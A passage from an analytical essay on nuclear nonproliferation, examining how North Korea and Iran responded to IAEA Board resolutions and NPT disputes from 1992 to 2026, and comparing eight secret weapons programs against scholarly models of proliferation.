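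In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and said it had reprocessed fuel only once at the new plant, in 1990, obtaining a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Reprocessing separates used fuel into plutonium and waste, which should carry matching traces of the original fuel, but the traces in the inspectors' samples did not match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council in a briefing that the mismatch pointed to both plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown anyone (IAEA, 1993). He compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. The samples also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, though they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

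The inspectors therefore looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit a building near the reprocessing plant, where they saw one storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now concealed. Pictures taken that autumn showed workers burying what looked like a waste store, removing the road to it and planting trees.

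### The demand for a special inspection

The IAEA may ask for a *special inspection*, in addition to its routine visits or outside the places it routinely inspects, if a state's information is not good enough for the agency to do its job. Under the safeguards agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency first consults the state and tries to get its consent. If they disagree, the dispute can go through a settlement procedure. But if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", the state must act without delay, whether or not that procedure has begun.

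Blix tried to avoid using this power, because the agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, had earlier invited IAEA officials to see places not on the list, and late in 1992 Blix asked for two visits under that invitation. When those requests and a January mission to Pyongyang failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

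North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had learned about them from a third party. The agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples, and that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. North Korea had some reason to worry about spying, since it regarded the United States as an enemy and suspected it of supplying the intelligence, but that does not explain why the plutonium and the waste did not match.

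On 25 February the Board, meeting in closed session, looked at the satellite pictures and adopted a resolution that called access "essential and urgent". The resolution passed without a vote, and even China, North Korea's most important supporter, did not block it. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It mainly cited the resolution and the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war.

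Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement would remain in force during the three-month notice period, but North Korea still refused to admit inspectors. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against and Pakistan among those abstaining, according to The Independent. The Council's resolution of 11 May called on North Korea to comply but did not mention sanctions, which China opposed. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that China wanted the United States to negotiate and would not promise to withhold its veto from stronger measures.

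The United States then opened direct talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it.

### What the Agreed Framework froze and what it postponed

After suspending its withdrawal, North Korea claimed a special position, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but not do the wider checks that the agreement required. According to *Addendum dated 11 October 1993 to the report by the Director General* (Blix, 1993), in September 1993 North Korea described the inspections it had accepted as carrying out a "policy commitment".

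In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented the measurements needed to test its claim that this was the reactor's first load. An earlier load could have supplied a good deal of undeclared plutonium. On 10 June the IAEA Board condemned the unloading and cut off all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea quit the IAEA. The agency held that the safeguards agreement remained in force because it depended on membership of the NPT.

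The United States prepared for war. Bill Clinton said in 2002 that his administration had drawn up plans to destroy the reactors and had told North Korea it would attack unless the program ended. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped defuse the crisis. On 21 October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and its fuel factory, and to stop building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. North Korea also promised to remain in the NPT and eventually to dismantle the frozen plants. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. A US-led consortium would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime.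 According to du Preez and Potter, the United States also agreed to normalize relations and to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

North Korea had until the delivery of the new reactors' key nuclear parts to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration, the dispute that had started the crisis. The IAEA (1996) reported that North Korea was still declining important inspection measures, and seventeen rounds of technical talks settled none of the main questions. The agency estimated in 2000 that checking the declaration would take three to four years. Since the reactor parts were due in mid-2005, that work needed to begin by about 2002, but North Korea would not discuss it. A second confrontation over inspections was therefore likely even without the discovery that came first.

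The freeze stopped plutonium production at the frozen plants for eight years, and inspectors on site could confirm it. But it did nothing about the plutonium North Korea had already separated. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* reports that a State Department official said in January 2003 that American intelligence believed North Korea had made one or two weapons from plutonium produced before the deal.

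The cameras at Yongbyon also did not cover uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that requires no reactor and that a state can pursue in ordinary-looking buildings elsewhere. North Korea began secret work on enrichment during the freeze, though outsiders do not know exactly when. By 2003 there were reports of help from Pakistan, the home of Libya's supplier, A. Q. Khan.

### From the oil cutoff to the first test

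In early October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about North Korea's enrichment work. He said they admitted it the next day, but North Korea later denied admitting it. The denial became less believable because by 2010 North Korea was saying that it was developing an enrichment program, though this does not show how far the work had advanced in 2002.

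The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003) follows the next three months almost day by day:

| Date | Decisions against North Korea | What North Korea did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2002 | Consortium suspends the oil deliveries | |
| 29 November | IAEA Board asks it to explain the reported enrichment | Rejects the resolution on 2 December |
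| 12 December | | Ends the freeze, citing the loss of the oil |
| 21–24 December | | Cuts seals and disables cameras at Yongbyon |
| 27 December | | Orders the inspectors out |
| 6 January 2003 | Board unanimously calls for their return | |
| 10 January | | Announces that it will leave the NPT the next day |

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, said on 8 January that he expected an answer within days, or weeks at most, and that otherwise the Board would take the matter to the Security Council. North Korea responded by withdrawing and said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

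The Board referred North Korea to the Council on 12 February. The vote, recorded in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003), was 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the referral premature and said that it would have supported the resolution if the United States had agreed to direct talks. On 8 April China blocked a statement criticizing North Korea. The Council met behind closed doors the next day, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern".

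Two weeks later, North Korean officials told an American delegation in Beijing that their country had nuclear weapons. In September 2005, in talks that also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea agreed to give them up and return to the NPT. The deal soon ran into trouble over when North Korea would get a light-water reactor, and over American action against a bank in Macao that held North Korean money. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. The yield was probably less than one kiloton, but the test ended any doubt that the country had a weapons program. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions, which it had not done after the 1993 and 2003 referrals.

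### Was the withdrawal valid?

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and in 2003 North Korea gave one day. It argued that 89 days had already passed in 1993 before it suspended its first notice, so only one remained. This argument depends on a state being able to pause a notice and restart it ten years later, which the treaty does not provide for. If it did, a state could remain one day from withdrawal indefinitely, and other members would have only a day to respond.

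This objection affects the date of North Korea's exit more than whether it left. If the announcement of 10 January counts as a new notice, the exit took effect on 10 April 2003, which du Preez and Potter described as the generally held view. Until then North Korea still had to cooperate with the IAEA, so the Board had good grounds in February to declare the safeguards agreement binding.

Bunn and Timerbaev also reject North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. They argue that a military exercise held many times before was hardly an extraordinary event, and that alleged bias among inspectors had little to do with the treaty's subject. They add that North Korea had to rely on its 1993 notice to avoid a new three-month notice period, but that notice could not contain its newer complaints that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for a preemptive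 strike.

The second argument is stronger. The first relies on too narrow a reading of the clause, because fear of nuclear attack is surely related to a treaty on nuclear weapons, even if the fear was exaggerated. The United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, but North Korea said it did not believe this. Since the clause lets the departing state judge its own supreme interests, North Korea was probably free to leave on three months' notice.

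No one with authority has ruled on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. The IAEA says it cannot rule on this because it is not a party to the treaty. The treaty's members, its three depositary governments and the Security Council have issued no agreed statement. At the 2005 review conference, the chair held North Korea's nameplate aside, so that it was neither on the table nor formally removed. In 2010, UN documents still listed North Korea as a member, with a note that its status was uncertain.

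The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for leaving open whether North Korea has left the treaty. If North Korea came back, members could say that no state had ever officially left. If they recognized the exit, they would have to either punish a state for using a right that the treaty grants or do nothing, which would suggest that a member may build up a weapons program and then leave. They would also have to acknowledge a new kind of nuclear power, one that had promised as a member not to build the bomb. Leaving the question open avoided these problems, but it also allowed North Korea to demand concessions for returning to the treaty.

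### Did the votes drive North Korea out?

North Korea's secret plutonium work began before the votes against it. The country had separated plutonium by 1990, left some of it out of its declaration in May 1992 and was burying a suspected waste site that autumn, before the Board first called for special access in February 1993. The enrichment effort began after the censures of 1993 and 1994, so it is harder to tell whether the votes led to it. North Korea might have turned to enrichment because inspectors were now watching its plutonium plants, but that would be a response more to the freeze it had negotiated than to a lost vote.

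The case that the votes affected the exits is much stronger. North Korea responded to three Board resolutions by withdrawing: from the NPT after 15 days in 1993, from the IAEA after three days in 1994, and from the NPT again after four days in 2003. Its officials also made the connection, as when Choi wrote to Blix on 16 March 1993 that the "unjust resolution" and the American nuclear threat had endangered the country's supreme interests. A government's public reasons may be excuses, but the resolution had put North Korea in a real difficulty. Samples taken by inspectors might prove that it had lied, but it faced referral if it refused them while remaining a member. Leaving let it refuse openly and claim a legal right to do so.

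The Board's demand led to North Korea's exit because there was probably something to find at the two sites. A state with nothing to hide would have found the same resolution irritating. The censure made the dispute public and changed when North Korea broke with the nonproliferation regime, but there is little sign that it changed what the government wanted. It may even have helped other governments by alerting them in 1993, thirteen years before the first nuclear test, that something was badly wrong.

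American policy in 2002 probably mattered more to the second exit than the Board did. North Korea ended the freeze four weeks after the oil shipments stopped and expelled the inspectors before the January resolution, which mainly demanded that it reverse those steps. Throughout the crisis it sought a promise not to attack from the United States, not the IAEA. Several outsiders also blamed the American approach at the time. Carter linked North Korea's actions to the missing oil and the unfinished reactors. Georgy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said it was unfair to call a small country part of an "axis of evil" and then accuse it of provoking the whole crisis. However, both men had favored negotiation all along, and Carter had helped bring about the deal that was collapsing.

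North Korea's withdrawal notices in 1993 and 2003 each followed a resolution of the IAEA Board that had broad support. China and Russia opposed strong action by the UN Security Council in 2003, much as China had in 1993. In 1993 the United States agreed to direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 the Bush administration said it would talk about how North Korea could meet its obligations but would not pay it to do so, or, as a State Department spokesman put it, "pay for this horse again". North Korea did not suspend its second withdrawal.

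The American position was not unreasonable, since North Korea had taken the oil while working on another route to a bomb. The enrichment had very likely begun before Bush's "axis of evil" speech in January 2002, because such a program takes time to grow large enough for foreign intelligence to notice. American policy in 2002 therefore cannot explain why North Korea cheated on the Agreed Framework, though it can help explain why the discovery ended both the freeze and North Korea's membership in the treaty.

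It is less certain that a better offer would have kept North Korea in the treaty. Du Preez and Potter wrote in April 2003 that its behavior could mean either that it wanted better terms in another bargain or that it had decided only a nuclear arsenal would deter an American attack. The 2005 agreement supports the first explanation and the 2006 test the second, and the government may have moved from one aim to the other as talks failed. An offer like the one in 1994 might well have secured another freeze on plutonium. Getting North Korea to give up the plutonium it had hidden since before 1993 would have been much harder, and the Agreed Framework had postponed that problem.

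## Iran: two decades of lost votes, 2005 to 2026

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has never left it. Since 2005 it has lost more than a dozen votes in the IAEA Board of Governors, so we can compare how it responded to each defeat. Its first enrichment plant, at Natanz, was secret but was exposed before any of these votes. After most of the votes, Iran openly expanded its program or restricted inspectors, often within days. Inspectors have lost much more access since June 2025, following Israeli and American bombing.

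### Natanz was hidden before the first vote

Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985 and in 1987 bought drawings and parts from A. Q. Khan's network, which later supplied Libya. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003, more than two years before the agency's Board first outvoted Iran.

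Iran may have acted legally in building the plant unannounced, because the reporting rule it then followed required a state to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran did break its safeguards agreement by not reporting that it had imported uranium from China in 1991 and had used some of it to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop.

Iran says it had to be secretive because other countries would not deal with it openly. After the 1979 revolution, German builders abandoned two unfinished reactors at Bushehr, and the United States later persuaded other suppliers, including China, to cancel sales. These setbacks are the best argument that decisions against Iran pushed it into secrecy, since Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised it access to peaceful nuclear technology. They explain why Iran bought equipment discreetly, but not why it hid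 experiments with uranium it already had.

The lost votes do even less to explain Iran's weapons research. Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons program until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. American intelligence agencies reached that conclusion in 2007, and in 2015 the IAEA assessed that the coordinated effort took place before the end of 2003. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. If these assessments are right, the organized weapons work ended about two years before the first lost vote.

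### The votes and Iran's responses

The Board criticized Iran several times in 2003 and 2004 without a vote, while Iran suspended enrichment and negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and the Board began voting. The table lists the most relevant votes. The counts for June 2024, November 2025 and June 2026 come from *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (The Iran Primer, 2024), *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) and *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (Cakirtekin, 2026).

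| Date | For, against, abstaining | What the Board decided | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Parliament passed a bill in November to end voluntary inspections if the Board referred Iran |
| 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol; began enriching at Natanz |
| 27 November 2009 | 25–3–6 | Told Iran to stop building its Fordow plant | Announced ten more plants two days later |
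| 19 June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Asked for access to two suspected sites | Objected, then agreed to the visits in August |
| 8 June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Asked Iran to explain uranium traces at three undeclared sites | Removed 27 cameras; installed more advanced centrifuges |
| 17 November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Called an explanation "essential and urgent" | Began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow |
| 5 June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Repeated its questions about two of the sites | Installed more centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz |
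| 21 November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Repeated them and asked for a full report | Sharply raised its output of 60 percent uranium |
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment site the same day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded access and an account of Iran's uranium | Formally canceled an inspection agreement |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Demanded a declaration of remaining stocks, and access to check them | Kept the bombed sites closed |
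| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | Offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

The percentages measure how much of the uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, but enriching uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work required to get there.

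In almost all of these responses, Iran contested the decisions openly. It usually announced the new centrifuges or told the IAEA about them, since they could put pressure on other governments only if those governments knew about them. But some of these open steps also made later concealment easier. After Iran removed the cameras in 2022, the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

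Iran had begun some of the steps in the table before the votes. It broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz in January 2006, three weeks before the referral, so it was already preparing to enrich. The site it announced on 12 June 2025 cannot have resulted from that day's vote, because Iran's nuclear chief described it as already built. Iran may have had several such steps ready and used each vote as an occasion to take one.

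The link between vote and response is much stronger where Iran committed itself in advance. A bill of November 2005 required the government to end voluntary inspections after a referral, and when a referral came, the government ended them within days. In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent if the Board passed no resolution, and inspectors confirmed that it had begun preparing to do so. The Board passed a resolution anyway, and Iran's stock then grew from about 182 kilograms in late October to about 441 by mid-June 2025. This is the best evidence that losing a vote made the program more dangerous, although the threat from Israel and the return of Donald Trump probably also encouraged Iran to build up its stock, and its offer might not have lasted.

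In June 2020 the Board voted to ask for visits to two particular places, and this time Iran agreed, ten weeks later. Iran could meet this limited demand without giving up any enrichment. It also needed support that August, because the United States was trying to restore UN sanctions over the objections of most of the Security Council.

### Fordow

Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, is the best candidate for secrecy that followed a lost vote. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their governments already knew about it. American officials believed Iran had disclosed the plant only because it had learned that they had found it.

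Iran told the agency it had chosen the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 as a backup, because other countries were threatening to bomb Natanz. It also said it had reported the plant earlier than required. In 2003 Iran had accepted a newer rule that states must report a nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. In March 2007, days after the Security Council's second round of sanctions, it announced it was returning to the old 180-day rule. The report was not late under the old rule, because no uranium had reached Fordow by September 2009.

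The IAEA replied that a state could not abandon the newer rule on its own, and that Iran should have reported Fordow when it decided to build the plant. Earlier that year, the agency's legal adviser had thought Iran was breaking its reporting arrangements, but found it hard to say that this alone breached the safeguards agreement.

The agency also questioned Iran's dates. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studied some of them, concluded that Fordow had begun as part of the weapons program that ended in 2003, and that the site was meant to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran calls the documents fabrications, and Israel chose which ones outsiders could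 see. But the early construction fits the institute's account better than Iran's.

Fordow's size also raised suspicion. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges there, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. A small backup plant might still have made sense if Iran wanted to keep some enrichment going after an attack on Natanz.

The project probably predates every lost vote, but the defeats may have affected its later course. Work resumed in 2006, the year of the first referral, which suggests the vote played a part. But talk of American or Israeli air strikes was also common that year, and Iran gave the threat of attack as its reason. The referral led to sanctions, which gave Iran its reason for dropping the newer reporting rule. Dropping the rule gave it a legal argument for hiding a plant it was already building. Even this link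 is uncertain, because a government building such a plant had reason to want the old rule back anyway.

### The American withdrawal and sabotage

Some of the largest changes in Iran's program were unrelated to Board votes. Under a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to enrich only to 3.67 percent, to keep a small stockpile and to stop enriching at Fordow for fifteen years. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. When Iran began exceeding those limits one after another a year later, the Board had not voted against it since 2012.

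Iran's next steps followed attacks on its nuclear program. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel, and within days its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and fewer inspections. Supporters had drafted the law before the killing, so his death may have sped up a change many members already wanted. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran said it would enrich to 60 percent.

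Iran has also moved more of its program underground. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran said it would build a replacement in the nearby mountains, at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. Construction there is at its highest level since work began in 2020, according to satellite image analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in Shafaq News' *Tehran warns IAEA resolution undermines non-proliferation* (2026). The analysts judged that the complex probably cannot enrich uranium yet, but they could not tell whether Iran had moved centrifuges there.

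Lost votes therefore help explain when Iran added machines or removed cameras, but not why it first broke the 2015 limits or first enriched to 60 percent. After the November 2022 vote, for example, Iran began enriching to 60 percent at a second plant, which it could do because it had learned how at Natanz the year before.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. This appears to be a mistake, and it matters because it places the finding after the strikes instead of before them. When the four Western sponsors introduced the June 2026 resolution, they said that the Board had made its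 finding "one year ago", according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the day after the finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran accuses the IAEA of having paved the way for the attack. The vote may have made the attack easier to justify, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024.

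The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In late June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. The lost vote and the attack came one day apart, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. But Iran cited the attack, and none of the earlier votes had led it to close all its enrichment plants to inspectors.

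The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's most enriched uranium is. It estimates that before the strikes Iran had enough 60 percent uranium for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Esfahan on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Davenport writes that, as of November 2025, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was, whether the strikes had hit it or whether it held nuclear material. Some centrifuges probably survived the strikes.

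In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran carried out none of them. Later that month the Security Council's old sanctions came back into force, and Iran declared the agreement void. Russia, China and Iran reject the legality of the sanctions. The Board adopted a resolution on 20 November, and Iran then formally ended the agreement. In a note published by Iran's Mehr News Agency, the country's mission in Vienna blames European confrontation and the November resolution for ending it. The resolution can have done little more than prompt the formal step, because Iran had already abandoned the agreement.

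### War and referral in 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. The war was still going on when the Board passed a resolution on 9 September referring Iran to the Security Council. Iran had promised two days earlier to retaliate if the resolution passed, but its mission did not mention retaliation in its first statement afterward.

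Iran also continued to admit inspectors to the one site it had left open, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They visited on 12–15 September, three days after the vote, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran's mild response does not show that it had come to accept such votes, because by then it had little left to withhold or expand. It had already shut inspectors out of the enrichment plants and said it was no longer enriching.

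Iran says the attacks, not its own choices, made inspection impossible. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says that it has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out while military operations continue. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western sponsors reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, and that they have long been ready. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four accused Iran of "stonewalling".

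Both sides are partly right. Iran could not safely admit inspectors to a site while aircraft were bombing it, and it has reason to fear that attackers would use a list of surviving material to choose targets. But Iran could have reported at least some of its uranium during the long pauses in the fighting, which included most of the period between the two wars. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has also made access depend on a permanent end to the war and on the United States meeting Iranian demands, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran is therefore also using access to bargain.

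Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether it now has a clandestine program. It may have uranium, centrifuges and a plant that inspectors have never seen, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. If secret work has begun, the bombing is a better explanation than the votes, because Israel and the United States attacked the sites that Iran had declared. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 gave Iraq a similar reason for secrecy.

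The 2026 referral has had little effect so far. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council issued a demand that July, imposed sanctions in December and added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*. Russia and China voted for the 2006 referral but against the 2026 one, and either could veto new penalties. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

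### Why Iran has not left the treaty

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT since at least 2006. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would withdraw if the Europeans took its case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the Board referred Iran a year later, but Iran stayed in the treaty both times.

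The most recent threats resulted from the war. Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduced a withdrawal bill on 28 March 2026, a month after the strikes began and more than two months before that year's first Board vote on Iran. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that parliament had not met in person since the attacks. Any bill it passed would also need approval from the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that can veto legislation.

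The referral seems to have revived the idea of leaving the NPT. Eleven days later, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a new push in parliament, and on 29 September a deputy speaker said members would consider withdrawal. But American forces had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the referral, which gave members another reason to be angry besides the lost vote.

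On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal and the country's defense doctrine, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Three days later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand". On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Iran had not announced a withdrawal by the start of December.

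Iranian leaders have not fully explained why they stay in the treaty, but several reasons seem likely. Iran bases its claim to a right to enrich uranium on the treaty. Leaving would weaken that claim in any negotiation and embarrass the governments that protect Iran in the Security Council. Russia, which supplies the fuel for Bushehr, does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant. The required three months' notice would also give Israel and the United States a warning and a new argument for attacking.

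Iran loses little by staying in the treaty. It has kept inspectors away from its most important sites for well over a year without leaving. North Korea, by contrast, faced the return of inspectors who might prove that it had lied. The threat to leave is also useful to Iran only while it remains a member.

The bombing has weakened some of these reasons. The spokesman for parliament's national security commission wrote in March that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", and it did not protect the plants that Iran had opened to inspectors. Fear of an attack is also a weaker reason to stay now that Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice. If Iran leaves, its notice will probably cite the strikes, which fit the treaty's phrase "extraordinary events" much better than another lost vote would.

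## What the cases share and where they differ

None of the secret programs described so far began because a state lost a decision in a regime. Some defeats did change what the state did next, mostly when the decision threatened something it was about to do or was trying to hide. The table compares the eight programs and lists their best-supported motives, though historians still disagree about several.

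| Program | Member of the regime? | Adverse decision | Did secret work come first? | Likely motive | How others found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | No treaty existed | Outvoted, 1946 | Yes, by four years | American monopoly | Fallout from its first test | Bomb in 1949 |
| South African bomb | In the IAEA, outside the NPT | Excluded, 1977 and 1979 | Yes | Disputed: regional threats or domestic politics | Satellites saw the test site, 1977 | Six bombs, later dismantled |
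| Indian bomb | In the IAEA, outside the NPT | Outvoted, 1996 | Yes, by over two decades | Threats from China and Pakistan; status | Its own test, 1974 | Open arsenal since 1998 |
| Iraqi bomb program | Yes | None beforehand | No defeat to compare | Rivalry with Israel | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Libyan bomb program | Yes | Censured in 2004, after giving up | Yes | Unclear, perhaps rivalry with Israel and status | Intelligence on its suppliers | Renounced in 2003 |
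| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | None | No defeat to compare | Scientists' lobbying; military habit | Defectors, from 1989 | Admitted in 1992; present status disputed |
| North Korean bomb | Yes, until 2003 | Censured from 1993 | Yes for plutonium; enrichment came later | Fear of American attack | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | Left the treaty; tested in 2006 |
| Iranian program | Yes | Censured from 2005 | Yes for Natanz; probably for Fordow | Disputed: threats and status | Exiles, 2002; foreign intelligence, 2009 | No known bomb; plants bombed in 2025 |

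Five of these secret programs were already under way when the states running them were outvoted. The nearest exceptions are North Korea's enrichment and the later construction at Fordow, but a lost vote explains the first no better than a negotiated freeze on plutonium does, and the second no better than the threat of air strikes does.

The defeats had very different effects, mostly depending on how much they threatened the program. The votes against the Soviet Union in 1946 and South Africa in 1979 took away nothing that either program needed, and neither program visibly changed course. India expected the test ban to bring more pressure against testing, and tested before that pressure could build. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it faced inspectors who might prove it had lied. Iran fits this pattern less well, because it answered even fairly mild resolutions with new centrifuges.

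North Korea is the only case in which inspectors' measurements gave the first strong evidence of hidden work. In the other cases, that evidence came from satellites, exiles, defectors, spies, the state's own nuclear test or its defeat in a war.

### Why these states wanted the weapons

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sorts the explanations into three models. In the security model, states build the bomb to protect themselves from foreign threats, above all nuclear ones. In the domestic politics model, they build it because it serves the interests of particular officials, scientists or politicians. In the norms model, governments build or refuse the bomb to show what kind of country they lead, for example a modern one or a great power.

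The security model fits the Soviet bomb and North Korea well, but it is easy to apply after the fact because almost every government can name an enemy. The model also does not explain why Ukraine and Egypt, both in dangerous regions, never sought the bomb or stopped seeking it, according to a summary of Sagan's argument by Arms Control Wonk (2011). Sagan thinks proliferation usually has several causes.

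*Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* argues that the other two models cannot replace the security model, because security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. The Soviet biological program supports both sides. It seems to have expanded when it did because a chemist wanted money for his field, but his argument persuaded generals who feared that the Americans were ahead.

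A lost vote matters most in the norms model, because it can feel like an insult or confirm that the rules favor other countries. India complained for decades that the NPT let five states keep the bomb and barred everyone else from having it. But the desire for status is a poor reason to hide a program, since a bomb brings status only if other countries know about it. Resentment of unequal rules explains India's refusal to join the treaty, and perhaps its open tests, better than it explains any of the hidden programs.

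A state that is refused equipment may buy it secretly without wanting a bomb, so supply problems explain secret purchasing better than they explain weapons programs. Iran and South Africa both said suppliers had cut them off from civilian technology they had been promised or had paid for. But Iraq was receiving a French reactor when Saddam Hussein ordered a weapon, and Libya had sellers for most of what it wanted.

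### When a state has reason to hide

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Vipin Narang, describes four ways that states interested in the bomb pursue it. A state can *hedge*, developing the ability to make a weapon while putting off the decision to make one. It can *sprint*, building one as fast as possible. It can work under the *shelter* of a great power that tolerates the program, or it can *hide*.

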